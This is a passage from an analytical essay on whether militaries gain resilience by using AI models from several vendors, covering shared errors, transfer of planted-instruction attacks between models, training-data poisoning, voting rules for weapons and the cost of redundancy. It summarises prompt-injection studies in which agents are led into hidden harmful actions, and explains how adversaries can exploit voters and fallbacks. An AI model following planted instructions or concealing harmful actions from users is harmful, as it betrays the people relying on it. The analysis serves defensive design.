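On HELM, whether two models came from different companies mattered much less than whether both were good. This is awkward for a military, which will usually want the best models it can get. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency when they had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones.

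The result means that when two good models are both wrong, they are more likely than two poor ones to give the same wrong answer, which a voter will then accept. Two good models may still be wrong together less often, because they make fewer mistakes. Some of the agreement may also come from errors in the answer key. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models may all give the correct one and be marked wrong.

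Models from different companies can also make nearly the same errors. One of Google's models and one from Writer, a smaller company, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A military that bought both would have had almost no diversity in the wrong answers to these questions, despite using two vendors.

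Shared mistakes also weaken the common safeguard of having one company's model check another's work. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, so a wrong answer counted as right whenever both models had made the same mistake. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one used for grading. A staff officer who asks Gemini to check a summary written by ChatGPT could get false reassurance in the same way.

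Models from different vendors may also make similar errors in forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Spiro concluded that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise".

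That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Spiro defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The same outcome enters both models' errors, so the errors are correlated even if the forecasts have nothing in common. If two forecasters pick their probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the events,

correlation of errors = Var(outcome) / (Var(outcome) + Var(forecast))

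where both forecasters' numbers have the same variance. If a third of the events happen, the variance of the outcome is 0.22. If the random forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, their variance is 0.0625, and the correlation comes to 0.78. Real forecasts aren't random, so this is not an estimate of what independent models would have scored, but a high correlation alone can't show that the models share flaws.

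Spiro also found that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave them about 11 points too high, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. People on the forecasting site that supplied the questions did much better, so better forecasts were possible. An intelligence staff that asked all three models whether an enemy was about to attack might take their agreement as confirmation when it partly reflected a common bias.

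Both studies used models older than those the Pentagon now has. Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining mistakes may overlap more if the pattern Kim and colleagues found continues. The programs that different companies' coding agents wrote in 2026 also tended to fail on the same inputs.

### Do planted instructions work on several models?

Models can share ordinary mistakes without sharing exploits. For military staffs that use language models to read documents, a major concern is that an enemy will plant instructions in those documents. Results from three tests on many models suggest rather different answers about how often such attacks transfer between models.

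In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested six models as agents on copies of popular websites. They ran every model on the same 630 combinations of a task and a planted instruction, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked on something that took it to the attacker's site. The attacks succeeded 13 percent of the time against GPT-5 and 43 percent of the time against DeepSeek-R1, with the other four models in between.

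Attacks that fooled GPT-5 also fooled the other five models 82.5 percent of the time, on average. For attacks that fooled DeepSeek-R1, the average was only 39.1 percent. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker could develop attacks against the most resistant model and expect them to work on weaker ones.

Part of this asymmetry arises because far fewer attacks fooled GPT-5 (about 82) than DeepSeek-R1 (about 271). About 73 attacks fooled both, which is 89 percent of the first group but only 27 percent of the second. A better test of whether the models share weaknesses is to compare the overlap with what independent failures would produce. If failures were independent, attacks that fooled GPT-5 would fool another model about 27 percent of the time, which is the average success rate against the other five. The actual rate was three times as high. For DeepSeek-R1, independence would give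 about 21 percent, and the actual rate was almost twice that.

The same figures suggest that adding a second vendor's model might have stopped only one in ten of the attacks that worked on GPT-5. Suppose an action went ahead only if GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 both chose it. 13 percent of the attacks worked on GPT-5 and 20 percent worked on Claude, so if the models failed independently, 2.6 percent would have worked on both. But 90 percent of the attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on Claude, so about 11.7 percent would have got through.

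Every model faced the same fixed attacks, so the results show how far the models' weaknesses overlap, but not how well an attack built to beat one model would work on another. An attack also needed only one wrong click to succeed, and a model can avoid that click by performing poorly in general. The attacks worked on LLaMA 4 Maverick only 17 percent of the time, but it completed only 22 percent of its ordinary tasks. A buyer looking for a model with different weaknesses should check that it can also complete ordinary tasks.

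*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that gave attackers more freedom. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. An attack generally counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several of the researchers worked for companies whose models were tested, but the participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

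No model resisted every attack, and some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. But Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 attacks from the competition that worked on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and on none of the closed models. These attacks are a selected group, so they show that some weaknesses are specific to a model but not how common such weaknesses are.

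Dziemian and colleagues warn that the competition may overstate transfer, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. This makes it harder to tell whether the same text fools two models, but it matters less to a military, because an enemy would adapt his attacks too. If a general strategy works on both models and only the wording has to change, he can still attack the second model with some extra work.

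However, in a September 2026 study of AI agents that make payments, few of the successful attacks defeated more than one or two of the fourteen models tested. This suggests that using several vendors would be worthwhile.

### Why the results differ

The payment result and the others may be compatible, because the number of models an attack defeats depends heavily on how often attacks succeed. Suppose fourteen models fail independently. If 3 percent of attacks succeed against each model, which is close to the overall rate in the competition, only about 2 percent of the attacks that defeat at least one model will defeat three or more. If 25 percent succeed against each model, which is the average in the website test, 73 percent of the attacks that defeat at least one will defeat three or more. A count of models defeated is therefore weak evidence about shared weaknesses unless it is compared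 with the count expected from independent models at the same success rate.

Whether an attack works across vendors probably also depends on the task. Clicking on links is a routine part of using a website, so agents from any company have little reason to avoid it. Payments are an obvious target for fraud, and companies may have trained their models to handle them cautiously in different ways, so an attack that gets past one company's precautions may fail against another's. Attacks that need several steps also give each model more chances to depart from the attacker's plan, and different models may do so at different steps.

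The kind of attack may matter even more. Every company trains its models to follow instructions, so an attack that exploits this tendency can be expected to transfer between them. An attack tuned to the quirks of one model should transfer less, like the image patterns that depended on a single surrogate. A test using general attacks will therefore tend to find more transfer than one using attacks tailored to single models, even if both test the same vendors.

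For a military, this suggests that buying from several vendors protects better against an enemy who has found one narrow flaw than against one who understands how language models generally fail. It also suggests testing each task separately, because finding that attacks rarely transfer between payment agents doesn't show that the same models would resist a false intelligence report.

Buying commercial models also makes the enemy's preparation easier. He may have to capture a drone to get its recogniser, but he can buy access to the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and practise on all three. The military versions may have extra safeguards or different settings, but they are closely related to the public ones. He can therefore keep only the attacks that work on every vendor's model, just as attackers of image classifiers got better results by practising on many surrogate models at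 once. Even if most attacks that work on one model fail on the others, that won't protect a military from an enemy who has already discarded those attacks.

### What the vendors have in common

Even competing companies build language models in similar ways. Spiro suggests that models share errors because the companies train on much of the same public internet, tune their models with similar kinds of human feedback, and use related architectures, though his study can't separate these causes. Kim and colleagues cite research that found ways to translate between different models' internal representations of text. If two models represent a document in similar ways, a passage that misleads one may mislead the other.

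Models trained on the same data are also exposed to the same poisoning. An enemy who gets misleading material into sources that several companies collect could give all their models the same flaw without breaking into any company. Switching vendors might then not remove the flaw. AI companies disclose little about their training data, so a ministry can't easily tell how much of it two models share.

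Models from different vendors can also share weaknesses if one company trains its model on answers from a competitor's, because the new model may copy the older one's mistakes. Such training could explain the near-identical errors of the Google and Writer models, though nobody has shown this. In July 2026, C4ISRNet reported that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train AI systems for defence. A model trained this way might make a good surrogate on which an enemy could practise attacks against the American models, although the report was about building defence systems, not attacking models.

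The vendors may also share equipment. Several may use chips from Nvidia and the same few cloud companies, which are also on the Pentagon's list. A failure like the faulty CrowdStrike update could then affect all their models at once.

The integrator, the company that connects the models to the military's data, may be the hardest thing to diversify. Toh and Mullins explain that Palantir owns Maven Smart System and licenses it to the military. The platform holds data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, as well as language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT leaves the platform and its data in place. If an enemy gets a false report into that data, every model that reads it starts from the same falsehood. An enemy who compromises the platform may also be able to alter what the models receive or what users see, much as faulty equipment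 in the American early-warning system displayed missiles that no sensor had detected.

As in the hypothetical drone fleet, these shared parts can cancel much of the benefit of having several models. Nobody has published an estimate of this effect for the Pentagon's language models, and making one would be hard without knowing what the vendors have in common.

### The case for using one model

Some researchers think monoculture has a worse reputation than it deserves. Hedden and Raghavan published a defence of it in 2026, but it concerned civilian decisions. That debate is often about hiring. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, one mistake by that model may get a person rejected everywhere.

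Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3 percent would get no interview. When each employer instead used a language model picked at random, about 20 percent got none. Using different models therefore spread interviews much less widely than independent judgement would have. An employer who passes over the best model for the sake of variety may gain little.

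Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, two of the researchers behind that simulation, argued in 2024 that monoculture can help applicants. They reasoned that about the same number of people get jobs either way, but when employers agree on whom they want, those people receive several offers and can choose the job they like best. So the average applicant may be better off, even though the unlucky ones are rejected everywhere.

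Part of this reasoning applies to military work. When no enemy is involved, as in drafting routine documents, a force should usually prefer the model that makes the fewest mistakes. Even under attack, a strong model can be worth more than variety. In the competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest. A force that divided its work equally between the two would have faced an average attack success rate of 4.5 percent, nine times the rate for the stronger model alone.

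But the argument about hiring depends on a fixed number of jobs. When a model wrongly rejects one applicant, somebody else is hired, so the mistake affects who is rejected more than how many are. The harm from an exploit isn't limited in this way. If a planted instruction makes a model leave a warning out of its summaries, the enemy can put that instruction in any number of documents, and no unit gains when another misses the warning. A military also has to plan for the day when every unit misses the same warning, whereas applicants rejected by every employer are a small part of the average in the hiring debate.

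## What should a weapon do when its models disagree?

How well several models protect a weapon depends on the rule that combines their outputs into one action. A rule that makes wrong strikes rare also lets more real targets escape, and an enemy who knows the rule can try to cause whichever error it makes easier. The right rule depends on which error does more harm and whether the weapon has a safe fallback when its models disagree.

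### Three rules for one decision

Suppose a drone carries three models that each judge whether an object is a target. Each model wrongly approves 5 percent of non-targets and misses 10 percent of real targets, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule for striking | Non-targets wrongly engaged | Real targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 5% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 0.0125% | 27.1% |
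| Majority must approve | 0.725% | 2.8% |
| Any one is enough | 14.3% | 0.1% |

A majority vote produces fewer wrong engagements and fewer missed targets than a single model. Unanimity almost eliminates wrong engagements, because all three models have to make the same mistake (0.05³), but the drone misses 1 − 0.9³ of real targets, because it holds fire if even one model fails to recognize the target. The "any one" rule rarely misses a real target but produces more wrong engagements.

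If the drone meets as many targets as non-targets, unanimity does the least total harm when a wrong engagement is more than 34 times as bad as a miss. "Any one" does the least harm when a miss is more than 5 times as bad as a wrong engagement, and a majority vote is best in between. But most roads carry far more non-targets than targets. With 100 non-targets for every target, unanimity is best once a wrong engagement is more than about a third as bad as a miss.

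The differences between the rules disappear if the models all make the same mistakes.

A force can also require different levels of agreement for different actions. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* suggests unanimity for extremely sensitive actions and a majority for routine ones. A drone with three models, for example, could turn its camera towards anything that two of them flag but strike only what all three approve.

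### How many models the enemy has to fool

If k of n models must approve a strike, an enemy has to fool n − k + 1 of them to hide a truck, or k of them to provoke a strike on an ambulance. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so changing the threshold makes one attack harder only by making the other easier.

The table shows this for three models, assuming the enemy has an independent 20 percent chance of fooling each one, whichever his aim.

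| Rule for striking | Models to fool to hide a target | Chance of success | Models to fool to provoke a wrong strike | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 1 | 48.8% | 3 | 0.8% |
| Majority must approve | 2 | 10.4% | 2 | 10.4% |
| Any one is enough | 3 | 0.8% | 1 | 48.8% |

The enemy would have a 20 percent chance of hiding his truck from a single model. Adding two more models and requiring all three to agree more than doubles that chance, because he needs to fool only one of them. If he can fool the third model 60 percent of the time, his chance rises to 74 percent.

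Making several models miss a truck is probably easier than making them all mistake an ambulance for an armoured vehicle. Requiring the models to agree unanimously before a strike therefore gives more protection against the harder attack but less against the easier one. This favours a majority vote where the two errors do similar harm. The argument is weaker where a wrong strike would kill civilians, because a force can look for a missed truck again but can't undo a strike.

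### Doing nothing is not always safe

A voter can also report "undecided" unless all its models agree. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) tested such a voter with two neural networks. With the drone's three models, it would leave 27 percent of real targets and 14 percent of non-targets undecided. If there were 100 non-targets for every real target, fewer than 2 percent of the undecided objects would be real targets.

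The drone still has to do something about those objects. Two civil systems that Knight and Leveson describe handle disagreement well by switching to a safe fallback. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors control the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that help the wings produce lift at low speed. The system continuously compares the programs' outputs. If they differ by more than a set amount, it disconnects after a fixed delay, and the crew can still land safely using backup procedures. The Swedish railway signals have a simpler fallback. They turn red when their two programs disagree, because stopping a train usually only delays it.

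Both systems have a safe state, a condition they can enter without knowing which program is right. A drone hunting trucks has something similar, since it can leave an uncertain object alone and keep searching. But its power is limited, and if it never finds a target that its models agree on, it may come down intact where the enemy can recover it and study its models.

Missile defence may have no safe state. If the models disagree about an approaching object, holding fire could let a missile through and firing could destroy an airliner. Waiting for more data is also risky, because a missile travelling at 1 kilometre a second covers 10 kilometres in ten seconds. Designers have to decide in advance which error the system will risk, and they may choose differently for a ship in a sea battle than for one near a civilian air route.

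Another fallback is to hand the case to a person. This requires a working radio link and enough time for that person to review it, and an enemy may be able to take away either.

### Disagreement as a weapon

If a weapon acts only when all its models agree, an enemy can trigger its fallback by fooling just one of them. A paint pattern that fools only one of three models doesn't change a majority vote, but it does prevent the agreement this weapon needs. If the fallback is to ask an operator, and each check takes a minute, 60 objects painted this way will occupy the operator for an hour.

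Researchers have exploited cautious behaviour in self-driving vehicles. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) describes how two boxes beside the road could stop a car that was about to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. The boxes were not in the car's way, but its planning software treated them as blocking too much of its view. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on such vehicles, lists denial of service as a class of attack alongside hiding real objects and creating false ones. Denial of service can overload a sensor and slow its processing.

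A safe state designed for civilian traffic can be dangerous in a war. Stopping may be the best response to a sensor fault on a public road, but under fire it makes the vehicle a stationary target. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) put malicious code into the lidar of a military autonomous vehicle, with technical help from the sensor's vendor. Cutting off the lidar data caused an emergency stop that looked like an ordinary fault, and adding false obstacles made the vehicle abandon its mission. When the code hid a real obstacle, the vehicle hit it. The cameras worked correctly during all three attacks.

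The fallback can also be weaker than the system it replaces. The majority voter in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* fell back on AlexNet, the least accurate of the three models, so an enemy who could split the vote three ways would then only have to fool AlexNet. The study suggests relying on the historically most accurate model in such cases, so that the enemy would at least have to fool the best model as well as split the vote.

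Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. *Design Implications From AFTI/F-16 Flight Test* (Ishmael, Regenie and Mackall, 1984) describes an experimental fighter with three identical flight computers and a much simpler backup. The designers kept the backup simple to make it reliable, but it lacked some of the main system's protections against loss of control. Switching to it during a steep manoeuvre could therefore cause a loss of control that the main system would have prevented. The paper concludes that a backup should protect the aircraft during the switch, even if this makes the backup more complicated. An enemy who can make a weapon's models disagree could choose the worst moment for such a switch.

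A 2008 crash shows that a system can go wrong both when its sensors agree and when they disagree. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water froze inside two of an Airbus A320's three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the wing, and they stuck at similar values, 4.2 and 3.7 degrees. When the crew slowed the plane to check its automatic protection against stalling, the protection didn't activate. The plane then rolled and pitched so violently that its airspeed readings diverged, which the control system treated as a failure of all three air-data computers. It switched to a mode with fewer protections, in which the crew had to adjust the tail's trim by hand. They didn't, and all seven people on board died. The crew's training and the low altitude of the check also contributed to the crash.

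Computers can also disagree when none of them is faulty. NASA's *Test Stories* describes how, during preparations for a space shuttle launch in May 2008, one of four computers disagreed with the rest. Three seconds later a second one differed from all the others, which stopped the countdown, and during troubleshooting the remaining two disagreed with each other. All four computers were healthy, but a cracked diode in a unit that sent them data had weakened some of the signals. The computers' receivers varied slightly in sensitivity, so each could read a different set of messages. An enemy may similarly be able to make image models disagree, without finding a flaw in any of them, by using a borderline object such as a truck partly disguised as a bus.

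Designers can reduce what an enemy gains by making the models disagree. A delay like the A310's filters out brief glitches, but not a painted pattern that stays in view. Recording every disagreement also helps, because a sudden rise in one area may be the first sign that the enemy has found a pattern that works on one of the models.

### The voter as a weak point

An enemy who can tamper with the voter doesn't need to fool any of the models. Accidental faults in the voter also set a minimum failure rate for the whole system. If the voter wrongly approves one non-target in a hundred, the majority system's wrong engagements rise from 0.725 percent to about 1.7 percent, and even perfect models couldn't bring them below 1 percent.

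For a yes-or-no decision, the voter can be simple. Three switches in series in the firing circuit, one controlled by each model, enforce unanimity without voting software. This design leaves very little to hack, although a switch can still stick.

Numbers are harder to vote on, because healthy sensors rarely give identical readings. A common solution is to take the middle of three readings. Designers often add a check that ignores any reading too far from the voter's last output, and NASA explains how this can make copies of the same voter disagree. Suppose three sensors read 91, about 100 and 109, and the limit is 10. One copy samples the middle sensor at 101.5, outputs that value, and then ignores the 91. Another samples it a moment later at 98.5, outputs that, and ignores the 109. The two copies now use different data, and the split can persist although every sensor is healthy. Running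 several voters therefore protects against a broken one but adds another possible source of disagreement.

The experimental fighter, whose three computers didn't run in step, had similar trouble. During one test flight, a change of software mode made each computer report that the other two had failed. Nothing was broken, but the pilot could no longer tell what the flight controls were doing and couldn't reset them.

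### Voting on boxes, tracks and text

A drone's recogniser usually outputs boxes drawn around objects in a picture, each with a label, and two models almost never draw the same box. The voter first has to decide which boxes refer to the same object. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, match boxes that have the same label and overlap enough. They measure overlap as

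IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by either box

and require at least 0.5. Two boxes of equal size pass this test only if one is shifted sideways by no more than a third of its width. An attack that shifts one model's box by half a truck's length, or changes its label from "truck" to "bus", therefore breaks the match even though both models have detected a vehicle. A unanimity rule would then report nothing, while an "any one" rule might report two vehicles.

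Nagao and Machida tested all 35 possible trios of seven detectors on pictures from a driving simulator, with no attacker. They scored accuracy with a standard measure that penalises both missed objects and false detections. Requiring all three detectors to agree scored lowest for every trio, and accepting a detection from any one of them scored highest for 31 trios. The measure gives no extra weight to a false detection that would get somebody killed, so these results don't make "any one" the right rule for a weapon.

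Even the best combination barely improved on a single detector. RetinaNet scored 0.588 alone, and only one trio beat it under any of the voting rules, with 0.593. Voting left some correct answers unused. In the most varied trio, at least one detector was right on 95 percent of objects on average, but all three were right on only 64 percent. For the 31 percent that only one or two detectors got right, the result depended on the voting rule, and none of the three rules provided a way to tell which detector to trust.

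Models can also disagree about tracks. A track is a series of positions over time that a system attributes to one moving object. If two trucks pass close together, one model may swap their tracks while another tracks each truck correctly. Both models still report two trucks in the same two places, so a vote on the boxes won't reveal that they differ on which truck the operator selected.

Free text is the hardest output to compare, because three language models that summarise the same intelligence report will produce three different texts even if all are correct. A fourth model could act as the voter and judge whether the summaries agree, but it could share the other models' mistakes or follow instructions that an enemy planted in the report. It is safer to ask each model narrow questions, such as how many armoured vehicles the report mentions near a particular bridge, and vote on the answers.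 This makes disagreement easy to detect, but the vote can't catch mistakes about anything that nobody thought to ask about.

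## What does diversity cost to build, field and maintain?

A second model costs extra to build, test, run, supply and secure. For software, Shape of Code gives the usual rule of thumb that N independent versions cost about N times as much as one. The actual cost can be lower because versions can share some work. But much of the cost of diversity comes after the versions are finished, and AI has cut those later costs much more slowly than the cost of writing code.

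### Building the versions

Separate teams can work from one specification and use one set of tests. If a share s of the cost of a version goes on work that all the versions can use, N versions cost

s + N × (1 − s)

times as much as one. With a quarter of the work shared, three versions cost 2.5 times as much as one.

Labelled pictures are the obvious thing for image models to share. If they make up half the cost of a model, sharing them reduces the cost of three models from three times that of one to twice. But all three models then have the same gaps in their training data. A ministry that wants different training data has to pay for more footage and more people to label it, and it should be suspicious of a vendor who offers a second model at a steep discount, because the vendor may be reusing the first model's data.

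Separate teams also take effort to manage. Each team asks about the gaps it finds in the specification, and somebody has to answer without steering all the teams towards the same design. Bishop reports an average of 150 questions per team in NASA's experiment with twenty programs, and 11 per team in a later experiment with a better procedure.

Language models have removed most of the cost of writing extra programs. *Galapagos* (2024) calls development and operation costs the largest challenge of N-version programming, and proposes using a language model to produce the versions "at virtually no cost". Its tool generated 234 variants from 30 reference programs and verified them as equivalent to the originals. After the compiler optimised them, 126 still differed from one another.

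A variant that always gives the same answer as the original program also repeats its wrong answers. Such variants could help against an attack that depends on how a program is compiled or laid out in memory, but voting among them can't correct a mistake in the original's logic.

Agents that work from a written specification can make different mistakes, but somebody has to check their programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* needed a separate reference program, with its own 82 tests, to judge the others. Requiring a variety of programming languages also wasted more attempts. The experiment admitted 18 of 23 Python programs but only 13 of 23 Pascal programs.

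The experiment's acceptance test was far too small to reliably find the faults that mattered. The circle mistake shared by many of the programs shows up in 419 of a million random inputs, so 200 random tests have only an 8 percent chance of revealing it. A 95 percent chance would take about 7,000 tests, each with a known correct answer. A reference program can supply those answers with little effort for a geometry problem, but people have to determine what each picture shows when the task is recognizing camouflaged trucks.

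### Testing and certification

Having several versions can make testing cheaper. Engineers can run them all on the same inputs and investigate any disagreement, which saves working out every correct answer in advance. Bishop calls this back-to-back testing. In one experiment with three reactor protection programs, it found 31 of 33 faults. In two other experiments it found a smaller share, 18 of 27 and 123 of 270, but still did as well as more laborious methods.

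Bishop suggests that procedure explains part of the difference. The reactor engineers examined all three programs after any disagreement and tested them again after each repair. The other two experiments counted a fault as found only if a majority of versions outvoted the faulty one, so they missed cases where the lone dissenter was right. A ministry would find more faults by paying people to investigate every disagreement, but comparing versions won't reveal a mistake that they all make.

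Proving that a vote among models is reliable takes many more test inputs than testing the models individually. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 inputs, a tester needs about 3,000 representative inputs without a failure. The tester can use the same 3,000 for all three models. But if the ministry wants to claim that their vote fails less than once in 100,000 inputs, it needs about 300,000, because it can't multiply the models' failure rates. Littlewood and colleagues conclude in their 2001 review that diversity doesn't help much in assessing a system's reliability.

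Updates multiply this work. If each of three vendors supports a current release and the one before it, a mixed fleet has six releases to test. A voting fleet has eight possible trios, and any new release changes the behaviour of every trio that contains it. The force can avoid testing all eight by approving one fixed trio at a time, but then an urgent fix from any vendor has to wait until somebody has retested the trio.

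### Computing power on a small drone

A mixed fleet needs no extra computing power, but a voting drone has to run all its models. Suppose each recognition model takes 30 milliseconds to process a picture, and the drone flies at 30 metres a second. The drone travels 0.9 metres while one model runs, and 2.7 metres while three run one after another on the same processor. The extra distance may not matter when the drone is searching a road from a height, but it could matter in the last second before impact.

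A faster computer would restore the speed, but it would make the drone more expensive and heavier and use more battery power. If it added $500 to the Hornet's reported price of $6,000, the price of 13 ordinary drones would buy only 12 with voting. Using three models would then have to raise the share of successful flights by more than a twelfth to produce more successful flights for the same money, before counting any loss of range. Sharing part of the network between the three models would save computing power, but an exploit that works on the shared part could defeat all three.

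### One better version instead

The money for extra versions could instead go into testing and improving one. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that, although the versions' failures overlap, a vote among three ordinary programs still improves reliability more than spending the same money on a single state-of-the-art program.

The evidence then available gave Hatton some support. One of the students' interceptor programs would have had to become 19 times more reliable to match three of them voting together. Hatton also argued that the advantage of voting grows as reliability targets rise.

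This second claim depends on the vote's advantage growing as the individual versions get better. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini checked this assumption against two experiments (*N-version design Versus one Good Version*, 2000). They imitated a better development process by removing the worst of the students' programs one at a time. They also compared NASA's twenty programs under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. The table gives some of their results alongside those for the programs by coding agents.

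| Programs | Failures per million, one program | Failures per million, vote of three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 by students | 700 | 37 | 19 times |
| Students', without the worst 4 | 191 | 26 | 7 times |
| Students', without the worst 9 | 70 | 1.5 | 47 times |
| NASA's, easiest condition | 38 | 18 | 2 times |
| NASA's, second-hardest condition | 6,387 | 100 | 64 times |
| NASA's, hardest condition | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 times |
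| 48 by coding agents | 387 | 131 | 3 times |

Littlewood and colleagues read the students' results as support for Hatton and NASA's as evidence against him. In the four conditions where NASA's programs were most reliable, voting improved reliability only by a factor of 2 to 5. The students' results support Hatton unevenly, since removing the four worst students' programs cut the advantage from a factor of 19 to 7 before it began to rise. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. Their own early modelling found that better versions could make failures overlap either more or less, and they concluded that one cannot assume diversity will always be cheaper.

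Suppose three versions cost three times as much as one, and tripling the budget of a single version cuts its failures to a third. Voting among three versions is then the better use of the money only if it cuts failures to less than a third. Voting easily does this with the students' programs, almost exactly matches the larger single-version budget with the coding agents' programs, and does better or worse with NASA's programs depending on the condition. If tripling the budget cut a single version's failures to a ninth, voting would have to cut them to less than a ninth.

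Other engineers have favoured a single version. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) describes a 2001 article in which Lui Sha considered whether a team with limited time should write one program or three, and almost always preferred one. The post itself argues that even a small chance of shared faults removes much of the benefit of multiple versions, and that other ways of tolerating faults are better value.

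Cutting the quality of each version to pay for more versions loses much of the benefit of voting. Bishop compares the chance that a single program has a fault with the chance that at least two of three do. If half of all programs are free of faults, the two risks are equal. At 90 percent, the risk with three programs is about a third of the risk with one, and at 99 percent it is about a thirtieth. Voting is therefore most valuable to a buyer who has already paid for careful work on every version.

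Littlewood and colleagues think the case for a single version is strongest where a project can freely move effort between versions. It is weakest where developers have already done all they usefully can on each version, or where the buyer is combining existing products. A ministry that commissions a drone recogniser can move effort freely. One that buys commercial language models, as the Pentagon now does from several vendors, is closer to combining existing products. It can pay for more testing and better safeguards around Gemini, but it can't spend the money for a ChatGPT licence on retraining Gemini instead.

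### The same choice against an enemy

All these comparisons count failures on inputs that no attacker chose. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, so if extra testing removes 15 of the 20 in a single model, the model is more secure only if the remaining five are harder to find.

In the hypothetical fleet of 9,000 drones, the enemy had a 20 percent chance of defeating every drone if they all ran one ordinary model. If extra spending on that model halves that chance, the average loss falls to 10 percent of the fleet, about the same as with three ordinary models that vote and fail independently. If the three share any weaknesses, the improved single model has the lower average loss. But it still leaves a 10 percent chance of losing every drone, compared with 0.8 percent for a mixed fleet of three independent models.

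So the better purchase depends on which loss the force is trying to avoid. Hardening lowers the chance that an exploit exists or that the enemy finds it, while a mixed fleet can keep part of the force working after an exploit succeeds. The US military has already had a long argument about whether to buy this kind of insurance for fighter engines.

### Two engines for one fighter

In the early 1980s, Pratt & Whitney was the only supplier of engines for the F-14 and F-15 fighters, and critics complained about its costs and its slow response to problems. Engine faults worried the Air Force more on the F-16, which has only one engine. The Air Force therefore paid General Electric to develop an alternative, the F110, while also paying Pratt & Whitney to improve its F100. The Congressional Research Service (2006) estimates that the government spent over $376 million to develop the F110 and $600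 million to improve the F100.

From 1983 the two companies competed for orders every year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. Its *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) reports that in the first four years of competition, the engines' whole-life costs were about 21 percent below the programme's original estimate. The saving was nearly 30 percent on purchases and roughly 16 percent on operation and support.

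These figures are less reliable than they look because they compare actual costs with a forecast. Nobody knows what Pratt & Whitney would have charged without a competitor. The Congressional Research Service quotes critics who saw "no evidence that the F-16 engine competition saved money".

The Pentagon planned to repeat the competition for the F-35, pitting Pratt & Whitney's F135 engine against the F136 from General Electric and Rolls-Royce. The table gives GAO's 2007 estimate of the remaining costs for 2,443 American aircraft, in billions of 2002 dollars. The range reflects how evenly the two companies would share the orders.

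| Cost | F135 alone | Extra cost of adding the F136 |
|---|---|---|
| Development still to come | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Engines | 17.6 | 2.1–3.0 |
| First spares, training, staff and depots | 3.2 | 0.13 |
| Maintenance in service | 31.6 | None assumed |
| Total | 53.4 | 3.6–4.5 |

The second engine thus added 7 to 8 percent to the remaining cost, far less than the rule that N versions cost N times as much would suggest. Most of the cost of an engine programme comes from building and maintaining engines, and the military needed the same number of them either way. The largest extra cost arose because each factory would build fewer engines and so learn more slowly how to build them cheaply. The estimate also left out development money that the government had already spent or committed.

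Development and testing make up most of the cost of a trained model, and they are the costs that a second version comes closest to doubling. Copying a finished model onto another drone costs almost nothing, so a fleet doesn't save on production by making half as many copies of each version.

The F-35's low extra support cost also depended on designing both engines to fit any version of the aircraft and to share some parts, such as the exhaust nozzles and the lift fan that lets the Marine Corps version land vertically. GAO notes that designing for both engines could mean compromises or extra cost. A fault in a shared part could also affect aircraft with either engine. A standard interface for AI models on a drone would lower support costs in the same way, but a fault in the interface could affect drones running any of the models.

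GAO calculated that competition would pay for itself if it saved 10.3 to 12.3 percent. These percentages are higher than the extra cost because the government would pay first and collect most of the savings decades later. GAO's 2010 update, *Joint Strike Fighter*, raised the estimated extra cost to between $4.5 billion and $5.7 billion and put the break-even point at 10.1 to 12.6 percent.

The Pentagon wasn't persuaded. It stopped requesting money for the second engine, the F136, starting with its 2007 budget, but Congress kept funding it until 2010. In February 2010, the Pentagon projected that supporting the F136 through 2016 would cost another $2.9 billion, and it later ended the programme because it doubted that competition would save enough to justify the expense. GAO found that the projection was never meant to be a detailed estimate and relied largely on data and assumptions from 2007.

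Most of this dispute was about whether competition would lower prices, but resilience was a separate and perhaps better argument for a second engine. Pentagon advisory groups in 1998 and 2002 judged that the second engine would affect costs only marginally but would improve fleet readiness. GAO pointed out that the F135 was derived from the F-22's engine, so almost the entire American fighter fleet could come to depend on similar engine cores from one company. It considered a fleet-wide grounding unlikely given current performance, and a simultaneous fault in both types of engine even less likely.

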